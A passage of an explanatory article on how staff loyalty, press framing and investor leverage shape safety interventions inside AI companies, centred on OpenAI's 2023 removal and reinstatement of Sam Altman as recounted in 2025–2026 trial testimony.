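# How staff loyalty, public stories and investors decide safety interventions inside AI companies

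## What is a safety intervention, and whose cooperation does it need?

A safety intervention is an attempt by people inside a company to stop, slow, correct or remove a person or thing on the grounds that it endangers safety or safety oversight. At an AI company, directors, managers, researchers or several hundred employees acting together may intervene against a product, a contract, a policy or the chief executive. In the best-known case, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023 and took him back within days, after nearly all the staff threatened to leave.

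The definition depends on the reason people give for acting, and leaves open whether they are right. A board can misjudge a danger or use safety as cover for a quarrel, and motives are usually mixed. Two Harvard legal scholars, Fried and Reiter (2026), write in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* that OpenAI's directors acted "apparently in part for safety-related reasons". In their announcement, published by OpenAI (2023), the directors accused Altman of a lack of candour that hindered the board's work. This is a complaint about oversight, and they named no dangerous product. The definition excludes a dismissal over poor sales, and also an order from a regulator, who is outside the company.

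Interventions differ mainly in how much legal power the people behind them hold:

- Dismissing an executive. In the case of a chief executive, this normally takes a vote of the board.
- Blocking a release. Someone with a veto stops a model or product from going out. OpenAI's nonprofit parent, for instance, now has a committee that can block any company actions "relating to safety and security", according to Fried and Reiter.
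- Forcing a policy change by petition. Employees who have no right to decide the matter sign a common demand and rely on their numbers.
- Raising a concern internally. In 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who worked on AI ethics at Google, co-wrote a paper on the harms of large language models. Feldman, Foulds and Pan (2025), in *Can Generative AI be Egalitarian?*, recount that a manager told Google's researchers to retract it or take their names off. Both women were gone within months, Mitchell by dismissal and Gebru in what Google called a resignation and Gebru called a firing.
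- Going public. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind current AI, quit Google in 2023 so as to speak freely about the technology's dangers.

A director has a legal right to vote to dismiss an executive and a petitioner does not, but this right improves the director's chances of success less than one might expect.

### Formal and real authority

Economists have terms for this gap. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, define formal authority as the right to decide and real authority as effective control over decisions. They observe that shareholders have limited control over their boards, which top executives may dominate.

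Suppose an AI company has five directors and 200 staff. Its charter lets the directors dismiss the chief executive by majority vote, and one Friday three of them do. Nobody disputes that the vote is valid. But the directors cannot train a model, keep the servers running or answer customers themselves. If 180 of the staff refuse on Monday to work for the replacement, the board must either reinstate the old chief executive or lose most of the staff, even though its formal authority has not changed since Friday.

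In Aghion and Tirole's own model, the gap comes from information, even if nobody refuses anything. A superior (a board, say) and a subordinate (a chief executive) must pick one of several projects that look identical until somebody investigates. The board learns what the projects are worth with probability E, and the executive with probability e. If the board is informed, it picks its favourite. If only the executive is informed, the board can still overrule the executive's proposal, but it does best to approve it, since a blind choice could turn out much worse. The board therefore gets its favourite with probability E, and the executive with probability (1 − E) × e. Suppose a part-time board has E = 0.2 and a full-time executive has e = 0.9. The board then gets its way 20 per cent of the time and the executive 72 per cent. In the remaining 8 per cent, neither knows enough to act.

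The executive may have good reason to keep the board uninformed. Suppose the board's preferred project would give the executive a fraction β of the benefit of the executive's own preferred project. If the board is informed, the executive can expect β. If the board knows nothing, the executive can expect e, the chance of having found the better project and getting it through. The executive therefore does better by briefing the board only when β is larger than e. If β is 0.5 and e is 0.9, the executive does better by saying nothing. An executive whom the board could not overrule would not have this reason to withhold information. This is a problem for safety oversight, because directors who meet a few times a year learn about dangers largely from the executive, whom they may one day need to dismiss.

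Aghion and Tirole also describe "contingent delegation", an arrangement closer to a board's power of dismissal. The subordinate acts without asking first, and the superior can step in afterwards but loses a lot by doing so. A sensible superior therefore steps in only when leaving things alone would do more damage. Their examples of such losses include a golden parachute, the payoff a departing executive collects. In an AI company, the larger part of the loss may come from how other people respond, and anyone who can increase that loss has some of the real authority.

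Aghion and Tirole's basic model leaves out this kind of resistance. The subordinate never wants to quit, because they assume that the superior's choices never leave the subordinate worse off than doing nothing would. They point out that quitting naturally enters the model once a decision can hurt the subordinate badly. They also quote Herbert Simon's 1951 definition of authority, which fits the invented company better. Under it, a boss has authority over a worker only as far as the worker permits, within what Simon called an "area of acceptance". Real authority over an AI company thus depends on both knowing what is going on and having people go along, and a board can lack either.

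### Exit, voice and loyalty

People who will not go along with an organisation can leave or stay and press for change. The economist Albert Hirschman called these options exit and voice in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the standard account of how people respond when a firm, an organisation or a state gets worse. Loyalty affects the choice because people attached to an organisation put off leaving and try harder to fix it first. Voice also has more influence when people can credibly threaten to leave. But if leaving is too easy, the members who care most about quality tend to go early, and the organisation loses its best critics.

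A staff petition is a form of voice. Hinton's departure was exit, and he then used voice from outside. In November 2023, OpenAI's employees combined voice with the threat of exit when they signed a letter making a demand and threatening to resign if it was refused.

That letter also went against the directors who had intervened. Anyone in the company can use exit or voice, including people who think the intervention is a mistake. Hirschman discussed loyalty mainly as attachment to an organisation, but in a fight over a chief executive people may be loyal to different things. Here, loyalty means attachment to a leader, to colleagues or to a mission that makes a person stay and support them at some sacrifice. A researcher may have joined a company for its safety mission and also owe their career to the executive whom the board has just removed in the name of that mission. It is hard to predict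 which attachment will be stronger.

### What staff, the public and investors can withhold

Staff can withhold their work, along with knowledge that nobody has written down. This threat is especially strong in AI. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025) describes OpenAI's workforce as "irreplaceable" and AI startups as unusually dependent on scarce talent. By Fried and Reiter's count, 700 of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave. No board could have replaced that many people before customers noticed. Staff can also withhold smaller things, such as a signature on a colleague's petition or a frank answer to a director's question.

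The press and the public can withhold belief. Most people hear about a boardroom dispute through a frame, meaning a way of telling events that selects a problem, a cause, a moral judgement and a remedy. News coverage can present a dismissal as guardians doing their duty or as a clumsy faction wrecking a good company, and for the first few days the known facts may fit either account. Employees and investors read the same coverage, so the frame reaches the people whose cooperation the board needs most. Public attention may be the only leverage that someone with no formal authority has. Feldman and colleagues quote the researcher Julien Cornebise, who said of the Google case that some large technology companies back ethical causes only while the good publicity outweighs the extra scrutiny. If he is right, an employee whose story no newspaper picks up has little leverage.

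Investors and suppliers can withhold money and computing power, and a company at the frontier of AI cannot go long without either. OpenAI (2019) said it was taking on investors because it would need billions of dollars for cloud computing, staff and supercomputers. Microsoft pledged $1 billion around that time and provided its Azure cloud services, according to TechRepublic's *How OpenAI’s Corporate Structure Works and Why Changing It Matters*. Microsoft put in another $10 billion in early 2023. It was therefore both a main source of OpenAI's capital and the owner of the machines. An investor of that size can also offer jobs to dissatisfied staff, which makes their threat to leave much more credible.

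### Who can dismiss the chief executive

Company law determines who holds formal authority, which varies a good deal between AI companies. In an ordinary corporation, the shareholders elect the directors, and the directors appoint and dismiss the chief executive.

OpenAI in 2023 worked differently. Its founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit, which has no shareholders. In 2019 it created a "capped-profit" company underneath, which let investors and employees earn a return up to a fixed limit. Companies rarely limit their profits in advance (Fortune, 2023). The first investors could earn at most 100 times their money, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board controlled the whole structure through several legal layers. Fried and Reiter call its directors "self-appointed" because no investor elected them.

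OpenAI's documents gave its board wide freedom to put safety ahead of money, perhaps more than any other company's. Every investor and employee signed an agreement that the company's duty to its charter came first, "even at the expense of some or all of their financial stake", and OpenAI printed the warnings in big purple boxes at the front. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake at any one time, and those who did could not vote on decisions where the interests of investors and the mission might conflict. By November 2023 most of the board was independent, and the independent directors held no equity.

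A public benefit corporation, a milder arrangement, is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, took this form. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, OpenAI's business has also had it since October 2025 and remains under the nonprofit's control. The form protects directors who give up some profit for the mission, but it doesn't ensure that the board includes anyone who wants to do so. Feldman and colleagues report that Andrew Kassoy, a co-founder of B Lab, a nonprofit network that promotes such companies, called the form a good start for OpenAI but not enough to hold it accountable.

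At Meta, which owns Facebook and develops its own AI models, the founder's votes matter most. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), the document it sends to shareholders before their annual meeting, lists Mark Zuckerberg as founder, chairman and chief executive. The company has two classes of shares with unequal votes, which concentrates voting control with the founder, according to the company-data site Medici List. For example, if a founder owns 13 of every 100 shares, and his shares carry ten votes each while the others carry one, he has 130 of the 217 votes, or about 60 per cent. Meta's directors stand for election every year. They could vote to dismiss Zuckerberg, but he could then replace them, so no board can remove him against his will. In 2026 the directors asked shareholders to reject a proposal to change the share structure, arguing that the existing one lets the board and management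 focus on the long term.

That argument has some respectable support. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* takes up a theory by the economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales, who hold that market pressure gradually strips companies of their social commitments. One defence they suggest to a well-meaning founder is shares with unequal votes. But this defence depends on the founder, and if the founder is the one endangering safety, the people inside the company can only speak up or leave.

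### Staff equity and tender offers

Technology startups pay employees partly in equity, a share in the ownership of the company or a claim on its future profits. Employees usually earn it gradually over several years, and its value rises and falls with the company's. OpenAI's capped-profit company offered "startup-like equity", with the same kind of cap that applied to investors.

Equity in a private company is hard to spend, because there is no stock exchange on which to sell it. A tender offer is one way out. The company arranges a sale in which staff can sell some of their equity to investors at a set price during a limited period. Imagine an engineer whose equity is worth $3 million at the latest price. In a tender offer the engineer might sell a third of it and walk away with $1 million in cash. If the investors take fright before the sale closes, they may cut the price or withdraw,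 and the engineer is back to owning a number on paper. (In takeover law the same term means a bidder's offer to buy out a company's shareholders. That is how *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* uses it.)

Equity of this kind gives staff much the same interest as investors. The *Harvard Law Review* chapter uses the term "superstakeholders" for employees, suppliers and others who are not traditional shareholders but hold a large stake in the company's future profits. Its central criticism of OpenAI and Anthropic is that both companies took care to weaken their shareholders but left their missions exposed to superstakeholders. OpenAI's purple boxes partly support this criticism. OpenAI used them to warn employees that the mission might one day cost them their money, but the warning could not oblige employees to keep working for a board that had put that money at risk.

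Equity also makes loyalty difficult to observe. Loyalty, as defined above, means supporting someone at some personal sacrifice, and an employee who supports a chief executive because the share price depends on it is making no such sacrifice. An engineer who signs a demand for the boss's return shortly before a tender offer may be loyal or may be protecting the sale, and nobody can tell which from the signature alone.

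## What happened when OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman?

Most of what outsiders now know about the dismissal comes from a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, left its board in 2018 and later started a rival AI company. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, accusing them of turning a charity into a business. His lawyers wanted a jury to distrust Altman, so they questioned the people who had tried to remove him. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director in 2023, gave a deposition (sworn testimony before a trial) in October 2025. At the trial in Oakland, California, in spring 2026, the jury also watched depositions from Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, and two more of the directors who had voted against Altman. Exhibits included text messages from the week of the dismissal.

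None of these witnesses was neutral. Murati and Sutskever have both founded AI companies, and the two other directors had lost their seats. When Sutskever testified, he still had a financial interest in OpenAI and guessed that it was paying his lawyers. If anything, these ties give his criticisms of Altman more weight. Text messages, where they exist, are usually better evidence than memory because their writers did not yet know how things would end.

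### Waiting for a majority

Sutskever had been thinking about removing Altman for at least a year. He would not call it planning, because for most of that time he saw no way to do it. He testified that he was waiting until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". In 2023 several directors left in quick succession for unrelated reasons. One was Shivon Zilis, an AI investor close to Musk. She considered Altman a friend, though she too had doubts about his candour, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman*.

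By the autumn, six directors remained. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever worked at the company. The three independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora, Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher at Georgetown University, and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. The independents needed a fourth vote to dismiss anyone, and Sutskever's gave them that majority.

The directors had their own complaints by then. Toner had learned of ChatGPT's release in November 2022 from screenshots on Twitter, a story she first told publicly in 2024 (Hetzner, 2024, *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired*). Zilis testified that the "entire board" had objected to not being told about the release in advance. The directors also believed Altman had not been open with them about his interest in a start-up investment fund that carried OpenAI's name.

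In October 2023, Toner co-wrote a paper that mentioned criticism of OpenAI's safeguards. Altman told her that it worried him because the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. According to The Verge's live blog of the trial, *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle* (Field and Lopatto, 2026), Toner testified that Altman told Sutskever that another director wanted her to resign, which that director denied saying. Sutskever himself thought the paper close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director to publish, and he had at one point supported removing her. The four people who voted Altman out had no long history of acting together, which may help explain how quickly they split.

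### The memo

After Sutskever described his worries to the independent directors, at least one of them, most likely D'Angelo, asked whether he had screenshots. Sutskever wrote a 52-page memo. Its first page accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and setting them against each other. Sutskever thought the board should fire Altman. He also sent the board a second memo, about Brockman.

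Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) described Sutskever's trial testimony as an account of a year spent collecting evidence for the board. The deposition suggests a less methodical process, in which he had private doubts for a year or more and then put together a document when asked.

Sutskever feared a leak, so he sent the memo only to the three independent directors, in a self-deleting email. He kept it from Altman because he believed that if Altman knew about the discussions, he "would just find a way to make them disappear". This reversed the information problem in Aghion and Tirole's model, because directors who suspected the chief executive of withholding information from them now had to hide their deliberations from him.

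The secrecy made the memo less reliable. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever checked very little of what she told him. For example, the memo said that Y Combinator, the start-up investor that Altman used to run, had pushed him out for similar behaviour. Sutskever heard this from Murati, who had heard it from Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, but he never asked Lightcap about it. He also didn't ask Brockman about a claim that an earlier employer had in effect fired Brockman, or speak to the staff member who had sat in on tense meetings between Murati and Altman. When asked why, Sutskever said that it had not occurred to him and that he had "fully believed" Murati.

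The memo suggested people the directors might want to interview, but Sutskever recalled no discussion among the directors about interviewing them. Toner testified that the board did not give Altman or Brockman a chance to answer, pull their personnel files, or consult Microsoft or any other investor. Sutskever later called the process rushed and blamed the board's inexperience. He said he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this".

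The memo may still have been right. Murati has since stood by her main criticisms under oath, and some of them were old. *Mira Murati’s deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman’s ouster*, an article in The Verge (Field, 2026), reports that she wrote a list of complaints in September 2022 and apparently shared it with Altman. The list described "constant panic" over projects and people, and asked him to bring his worries to her directly. McCauley also testified that several senior people had raised concerns. But the directors' written case relied heavily on Murati, and they had no assurance that she would defend it in public. If she didn't, they would have to explain their decision without their main witness.

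### From the vote to the return

On Thursday 16 November 2023, Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive. They told Altman on a video call the next day and announced it in a short statement citing his lack of candour. They also removed Brockman from the board, leaving themselves as its only members.

Sutskever had not expected the staff "to feel strongly either way", but he was proved wrong within hours. McCauley testified that the board heard reports of Altman and Brockman phoning employees to say that there had been "an evil coup", according to Piedmont Exedra. The executive team told the directors that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman came back, and that its destruction would betray its mission. Toner answered that letting the company be destroyed could be consistent with the mission, though Sutskever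 remembered her putting it even more bluntly. He said he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that his answer that week was "definitely" no. Toner and Sutskever, two of the four people who had agreed to remove Altman, therefore disagreed about how much damage the removal was worth.

The executives' threat to resign was effective because they would have to run the company if the board stood firm. How close they came to resigning together is less clear. According to Vocolife's *OpenAI Chaos*, a summary of a news report on the testimony, Toner recalled that the whole executive team was threatening to leave.

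That weekend the board also considered handing OpenAI to a competitor. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had once been a senior researcher at OpenAI, and the accounts of his talks with the board conflict:

- News reports at the time, based on unnamed sources, had the board making the approach. It asked Amodei to replace Altman and perhaps merge the two companies, and he declined both, according to TechCentral's *OpenAI board ‘approached Anthropic CEO about merger’* (2023).
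- Sutskever did not know whether Toner had contacted Anthropic or Anthropic had contacted Toner. He described the plan as Anthropic's proposal to merge and take over the leadership. On a call that weekend, he said, Anthropic's leaders were excited but raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost at once. He was "very unhappy" with the idea. The other directors were much more open to it, and Toner seemed to him the keenest.
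- Toner has publicly disputed Sutskever's version, as Marketing AI Institute noted. She testified that a merger under Amodei was "worth considering among our set of difficult options".

The refusal described in one account may well be the "practical obstacles" described in another. It is still unclear who made the first call, and the answer affects how one judges the board. If the directors sought out a rival within two days of the dismissal, they had probably not lined up a successor they could rely on. Merely listening to an offer would have been less drastic. Either way, the talks put Sutskever in an odd position, because his own memo had discussed an earlier episode in which Amodei wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Brockman fired. Sutskever thought those demands were unfair and faulted Altman for not rejecting them.

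Murati, meanwhile, was trying to use her authority as interim chief executive to bring Altman back. The board had given her that authority on Thursday, with the same signatures that removed him. On Sunday 19 November the board said in a statement that it stood by its decision, and Murati told Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that she was not putting her name on it. Between that evening and Monday morning she and Altman exchanged 78 text messages. Altman wrote that D'Angelo was trying to get the board to agree to some "configuration", which he and Nadella had turned down. He asked whether D'Angelo knew that Murati had rehired him, and she said yes.

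The directors would not accept it. Murati reported that they had taken her through "all the reasons" why Altman could not be chief executive and wanted a replacement that night. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI board spoke with Anthropic about possible merger*, which relayed reporting by The Information, the directors had already approached the technology executives Nat Friedman and Alex Wang. They settled on Emmett Shear, the former head of the video-streaming company Twitch. Murati described him to Altman as a "rando twitch guy", and Altman offered in the same exchange to "just walk away if that helps".

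By Monday 20 November nearly all the staff were signing a letter in which they threatened to follow Altman to Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Murati's name was first. Early that morning she told Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, that the board was close to resigning. When he asked whether it was "for real this time", she pointed out that Sutskever had signed.

After Sutskever signed, Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo still had three of the board's four votes and could have kept outvoting him. But Sutskever, the chief scientist, had started the effort to remove Altman, and he was the only one of the four who worked at OpenAI. Without his support, the board had no visible supporter among the employees it was asking to carry on.

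The two sides settled on Tuesday 21 November. Altman returned as chief executive, and Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a former joint chief executive of the software company Salesforce, who became chair, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. Altman regained his board seat the following March. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, told the jury she worried that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as their predecessors. She left OpenAI at the end of 2024, after it decided to dissolve her team, which had studied the risks of far more capable AI.

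### Why Murati's silence mattered

*New York Times* reporter Isaac (2024) revealed the following March that Murati had gone to the board with concerns about Altman in the weeks before the dismissal. Toner testified that what Murati and Sutskever told the board had materially strengthened the directors' existing concerns. The board then made Murati interim chief executive, presumably expecting her to support the dismissal, or at least not oppose it, because she had supplied so much of the evidence for it.

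Toner said Murati was instead "strikingly unsupportive" and "remarkably passive". According to Toner, Murati did not want to stay on as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" its decision. Toner thought this was backwards, and said Murati was waiting to see how the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner believed staff would take the decision seriously if Murati told them that her own conversations with the board had contributed to it, but Murati seemed to have no interest in doing so.

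This argument has some merit. The staff letter listed Murati's replacement by Shear among the board's offences, so the people who signed it evidently trusted her. They did not know that Murati, the first to sign, had provided most of the screenshots in the memo. Employees who saw the chief technology officer campaigning for Altman's return could reasonably conclude that no senior manager had found anything seriously wrong. The directors knew otherwise, but they could not say so without exposing Murati as a source, and she now supported Altman's return.

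Murati says the board had forfeited her support. In her deposition, she said that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the directors "had not followed a process that could be trusted", as Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026) reported in an earlier part of The Verge's live blog. At a Bloomberg conference in San Francisco in June 2026, she said the company would probably have disintegrated if she had not acted quickly, according to *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免*, by the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (2026). She said that although the situation looked chaotic from outside, it was always clear to her that her job was to provide continuity and hold the team together. *Mira Murati resurfaces with AI governance warning, new product* (Dina, 2026) reported that she also argued at the conference that AI has too few structural checks.

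Murati's account of herself is coherent, because someone can think badly of Altman's management and still think that removing him this way would wreck the company. She testified that the problems with Altman continued after he came back. Her complaint about the process also has a good deal of support from Sutskever, who thought it was rushed. Her silence towards the staff is harder to excuse. She could have opposed the dismissal and still told her colleagues that the board's worries were not invented, since many of them had come from her.

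Toner thinks Murati's support might have saved the board's decision. But the staff had other reasons to want Altman back, including their equity, and they might have turned on Murati too. Her texts suggest she doubted that anything short of his return would stop people leaving. On the Monday, she wrote to Nadella, "It's very important that we don't lose researchers", and named the heads of two rival laboratories as the likely beneficiaries. It is unclear whether her support would have been enough, but the board had chosen a plan that needed her cooperation and had not secured it before the vote.

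### Was it a safety intervention?

The most direct evidence of a safety dispute concerns the Deployment Safety Board, which OpenAI and Microsoft had set up to review potentially risky models before release. Murati testified that Altman had falsely told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip this review (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*, The Verge). Asked whether she believed he had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*).

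Sutskever's memo to the board had a section on what appears to be the same episode. In its heading, Sutskever accused Altman of lying to Murati about the opinion of Jason Kwon, who had been the company's top lawyer. Murati later repeated the allegation under oath. The model was GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI released in November 2023. Toner testified that it came out without the safety board's review and that Altman had told the directors it did not need one. By the time of his deposition, Sutskever did not know whether the model had gone through the review or whether Altman had been for or against it, and he had never asked Kwon.

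Toner and McCauley complained more broadly that they could not supervise safety because Altman did not tell them enough. Toner said he had not given the board "candid and complete information about the safety risks" of OpenAI's products. She had also learned that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without the safety board's approval. She was used to not being told things, and concluded that Altman had little interest in helping the directors supervise him, as Robertson and colleagues reported. McCauley sorted the board's concerns into resistance to oversight, lies, and warnings from senior leaders. She said Altman's behaviour had led to "repeated crisis events", and she expected the stakes for AI safety to rise a great deal. Sutskever told the jury that Altman's conduct did not create a safe environment for developing AI, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

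David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers paid $1,500 an hour, connected the two complaints when answering a hypothetical question. He said a board could not accept a chief executive releasing a model without a safety review and wrongly telling others that it needed none, even if the model turned out to be perfectly safe. He had no view on whether this had happened. His point is still sensible, because directors who tolerate a false assurance about a harmless model have no reason to believe the next assurance.

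Murati, however, described her concerns as "completely management related". She had wanted Altman to lead clearly and to stop undermining her. Much of the memo fits that description. Apart from the safety review, the sections that lawyers discussed with Sutskever were about Altman allegedly playing executives off against each other, retaliating against Murati for her feedback, and making conflicting promises about who would run what. In one case, Altman had told Sutskever and another research leader different things about how the company would work. Such behavior could harm a company without making its products more dangerous.

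Toner said something similar in December 2023, when she told the *Wall Street Journal* that the board had acted over a lack of trust, not over AI safety (Robison, 2023, *One of the two female OpenAI board members replaced*). At the trial she again described a pattern of behaviour rather than a single cause. She discussed safety reviews more in her later accounts, but these do not contradict the earlier one. She has never claimed that the board removed Altman to stop a particular model.

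The new board's investigation reached much the same conclusion. A committee of Taylor and Summers hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed people involved and reviewed documents. The summary OpenAI published in March 2024 attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust between Altman and the old board, not to concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. The firm found that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him.

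This evidence is useful but weaker than it looks. OpenAI released its own summary of the findings, and readers cannot see what the firm learned about the safety board or how it dealt with Murati's allegation. Zilis testified that she was most troubled that the firm had not told the public what really happened. Sutskever had no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence but felt too far removed from the investigation to vouch for it.

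Altman testified on 12 May 2026 and disputed the testimony against his leadership, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI chief Sam Altman makes a high-stakes appearance in his court bout* (2026). Musk's lawyer spent much of the cross-examination on Altman's honesty. Lopatto (2026), watching for The Verge, thought Altman answered even the insulting questions rather mildly, though his calm doesn't show that he was truthful. Because he denied them, several of the central allegations rest on one person's word against another's.

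During the long exchange on Sunday night, Altman asked Murati whether to send the board the employees' letter. She replied that it would not matter, because the directors did not care if everyone quit; they just did not want Altman's "hand on agi" (artificial general intelligence, the highly capable AI that OpenAI exists to build). Murati was paraphrasing, and she was irritated with the board when she wrote this. But she had just heard the directors' reasons in person, and she had no motive to make them sound nobler to Altman than they were.

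If that is roughly what they told her, the directors did not separate trust from safety as neatly as the WilmerHale summary does. They thought that AI would become much more dangerous, that their job was to oversee the person building it, and that they could not believe what he told them. Removing him for that reason counts as a safety intervention because it aims to protect safety oversight. Personal grievances and bad management also played a part, and they seem to have been Murati's only concerns. Calling the removal a safety intervention does not settle whether the board was right. The directors had decent grounds for distrust, but they had not heard Altman's side, and they had put much effort into secrecy and very little into planning for Saturday morning.

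### The verdict in May 2026

Musk asked the court for tens of billions of dollars, a reversal of OpenAI's for-profit conversion and the removal of Altman and Brockman from their posts, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. A court order could have achieved the lasting removal of Altman that the board failed to achieve in 2023, although on different grounds. Musk claimed that the defendants had broken a charitable trust and unjustly enriched themselves.

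On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony, a jury of nine took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. The finding was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers adopted it and dismissed the claims, saying that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported it (Michigan Public, 2026). The time limit was three years, and the jury did not rule on whether OpenAI had betrayed its nonprofit origins (Fortune, 2026). It also did not need to decide whether Microsoft had helped in the alleged breach, or whether Musk's own attempts to poach OpenAI's staff should count against him, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

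The jury heard about the events of November 2023 only as evidence about Altman's character and OpenAI's governance. It never had to decide whether Altman lied about the safety review, whether he kept the board from doing its job, or whether four directors had good reason to dismiss him.

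## Why did nearly all of OpenAI's staff sign the letter?

Sutskever had expected OpenAI's staff to have no strong feelings about Altman's removal. Within days, nearly all of them had signed a letter demanding that he come back. Their reasons differed, and some of the most prominent signers distrusted Altman. At least one researcher refused to sign despite thinking the board should resign.

Employees could have signed out of attachment to Altman, attachment to colleagues and the mission, financial interest, or pressure to conform. One employee could easily have had all four motives. They are still worth trying to separate, because a future board would need to respond to each differently. Staff devoted to a chief executive may not care how good the board's evidence is, while staff afraid of being the odd one out might answer differently in a secret ballot.

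### The letter and the count

Most of the letter was about the directors. The staff wrote that the board had put their work at risk by the way it dismissed Altman and removed Brockman. They complained that executives had repeatedly asked for specific facts and had never received "any written evidence", according to InformationWeek's *500-plus OpenAI Workers Demand Board Resignations in Letter*. They also objected to the board's remark about letting the company be destroyed.

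The signers demanded that every director resign and that the board appoint two new lead independent directors and reinstate Altman and Brockman. They named Bret Taylor and Will Hurd as possible directors. Hurd, a former congressman, had left the board earlier in 2023.

The threat was less definite than the demands. Engadget's *Most of OpenAI's staff threatens to quit unless the board resigns* (2023) quoted the signers as saying that they "may choose to resign" and join Altman at Microsoft, which had promised them all jobs, and that they would do so "imminently" unless the board gave in. A cautious employee could sign because "may" did not commit anyone to quitting, but the directors still had to worry about imminent resignations. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) cited a person with direct knowledge of the talks who said the directors were at first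 prepared to find out how many people would really quit. They gave way before anyone had to decide, so the letter is much better evidence of how many people were willing to sign than of how many would have left.

The signatures came in fast. About 500 people signed on the Sunday night and roughly 200 more during Monday, as the NPR reporter Kerr told listeners that day. Copies of the list leaked at several points:

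| Signatures | Share of about 770 staff | Staff who had not signed |
|---|---|---|
| 505 (first leaked list) | 66% | 265 |
| 667 (later leaked list) | 87% | 103 |
| 702 (last leaked list) | 91% | 68 |
| 737 (reported final count) | 96% | 33 |

Other figures from those two days differ mainly because people were still signing. Silicon Republic (2023) described a published copy with 599 names when about 700 people had signed. Good Morning America's *Hundreds of OpenAI workers threaten to leave after Sam Altman ousted* (2023) reported at least 725, and The Irish Times reported 747. No list with more than 702 names seems to have become public, so the higher totals come from what people told reporters. The total of 770 staff also comes from the press. These uncertainties don't change the basic picture, but they mean that nobody outside OpenAI knows exactly how many people declined to sign, or who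 all of them were.

### Attachment to Altman

The simplest explanation is that the staff liked Altman and wanted him back. He had led the company through the release of ChatGPT, and the signers threatened to follow him to a new employer.

One psychological explanation for this kind of support is the social identity theory of leadership, which Michael Hogg set out in 2001. It holds that people who identify strongly with a group judge its leader largely by how well the leader represents what members have in common. Hogg calls a leader who does this well "prototypical". Alexander Haslam and his colleagues add that followers must believe the leader is working for the group and not for personal gain. On this account, support depends on the leader's relationship with a particular group, so an impressive record elsewhere may count for little. Support should also rise when something, such as an outside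 attack, strongly reminds people that they belong together.

Hains, Hogg and Duck tested part of this in a 1997 experiment with 184 people who expected to join small discussion groups. Each participant read a description of their group's leader. The researchers varied how strongly participants thought of themselves as a group, whether the leader was typical of the group, and whether the leader fitted the general stereotype of a leader. Participants who thought of themselves as group members rated the typical leader as more effective than the untypical one, while the others rated the two almost the same. Haslam and Michael Platow later found that students would say they agreed with an even-handed student leader's plan, but came up with arguments for a plan mainly when the leader had a record of taking their side.

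This might apply to OpenAI, where the staff worked with Altman every day and hardly knew the independent directors. Even Sutskever had little contact with Toner or McCauley in 2023, and he recalled seeing McCauley in the office about as often as there were board meetings. When directors they barely knew dismissed their boss on a Friday afternoon and would not explain why, the staff probably felt much more like one group.

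Still, rating an imaginary leader is very different from threatening to quit a job, and nobody measured how OpenAI's staff felt about Altman that weekend. Murati and Sutskever, who had supplied the case against him, both signed, which is direct evidence that some people signed without trusting him. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Sutskever said at the trial he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed. They knew far more about the complaints than an ordinary engineer did, so they are not typical signers, but since even they signed, a signature is weak evidence of devotion to Altman.

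The wording of the letter made signing easier. The staff wrote about the board's competence and their own work, and hardly praised Altman. Whoever drafted it may have said little about him so that people with mixed feelings about him could sign.

### Colleagues and the mission

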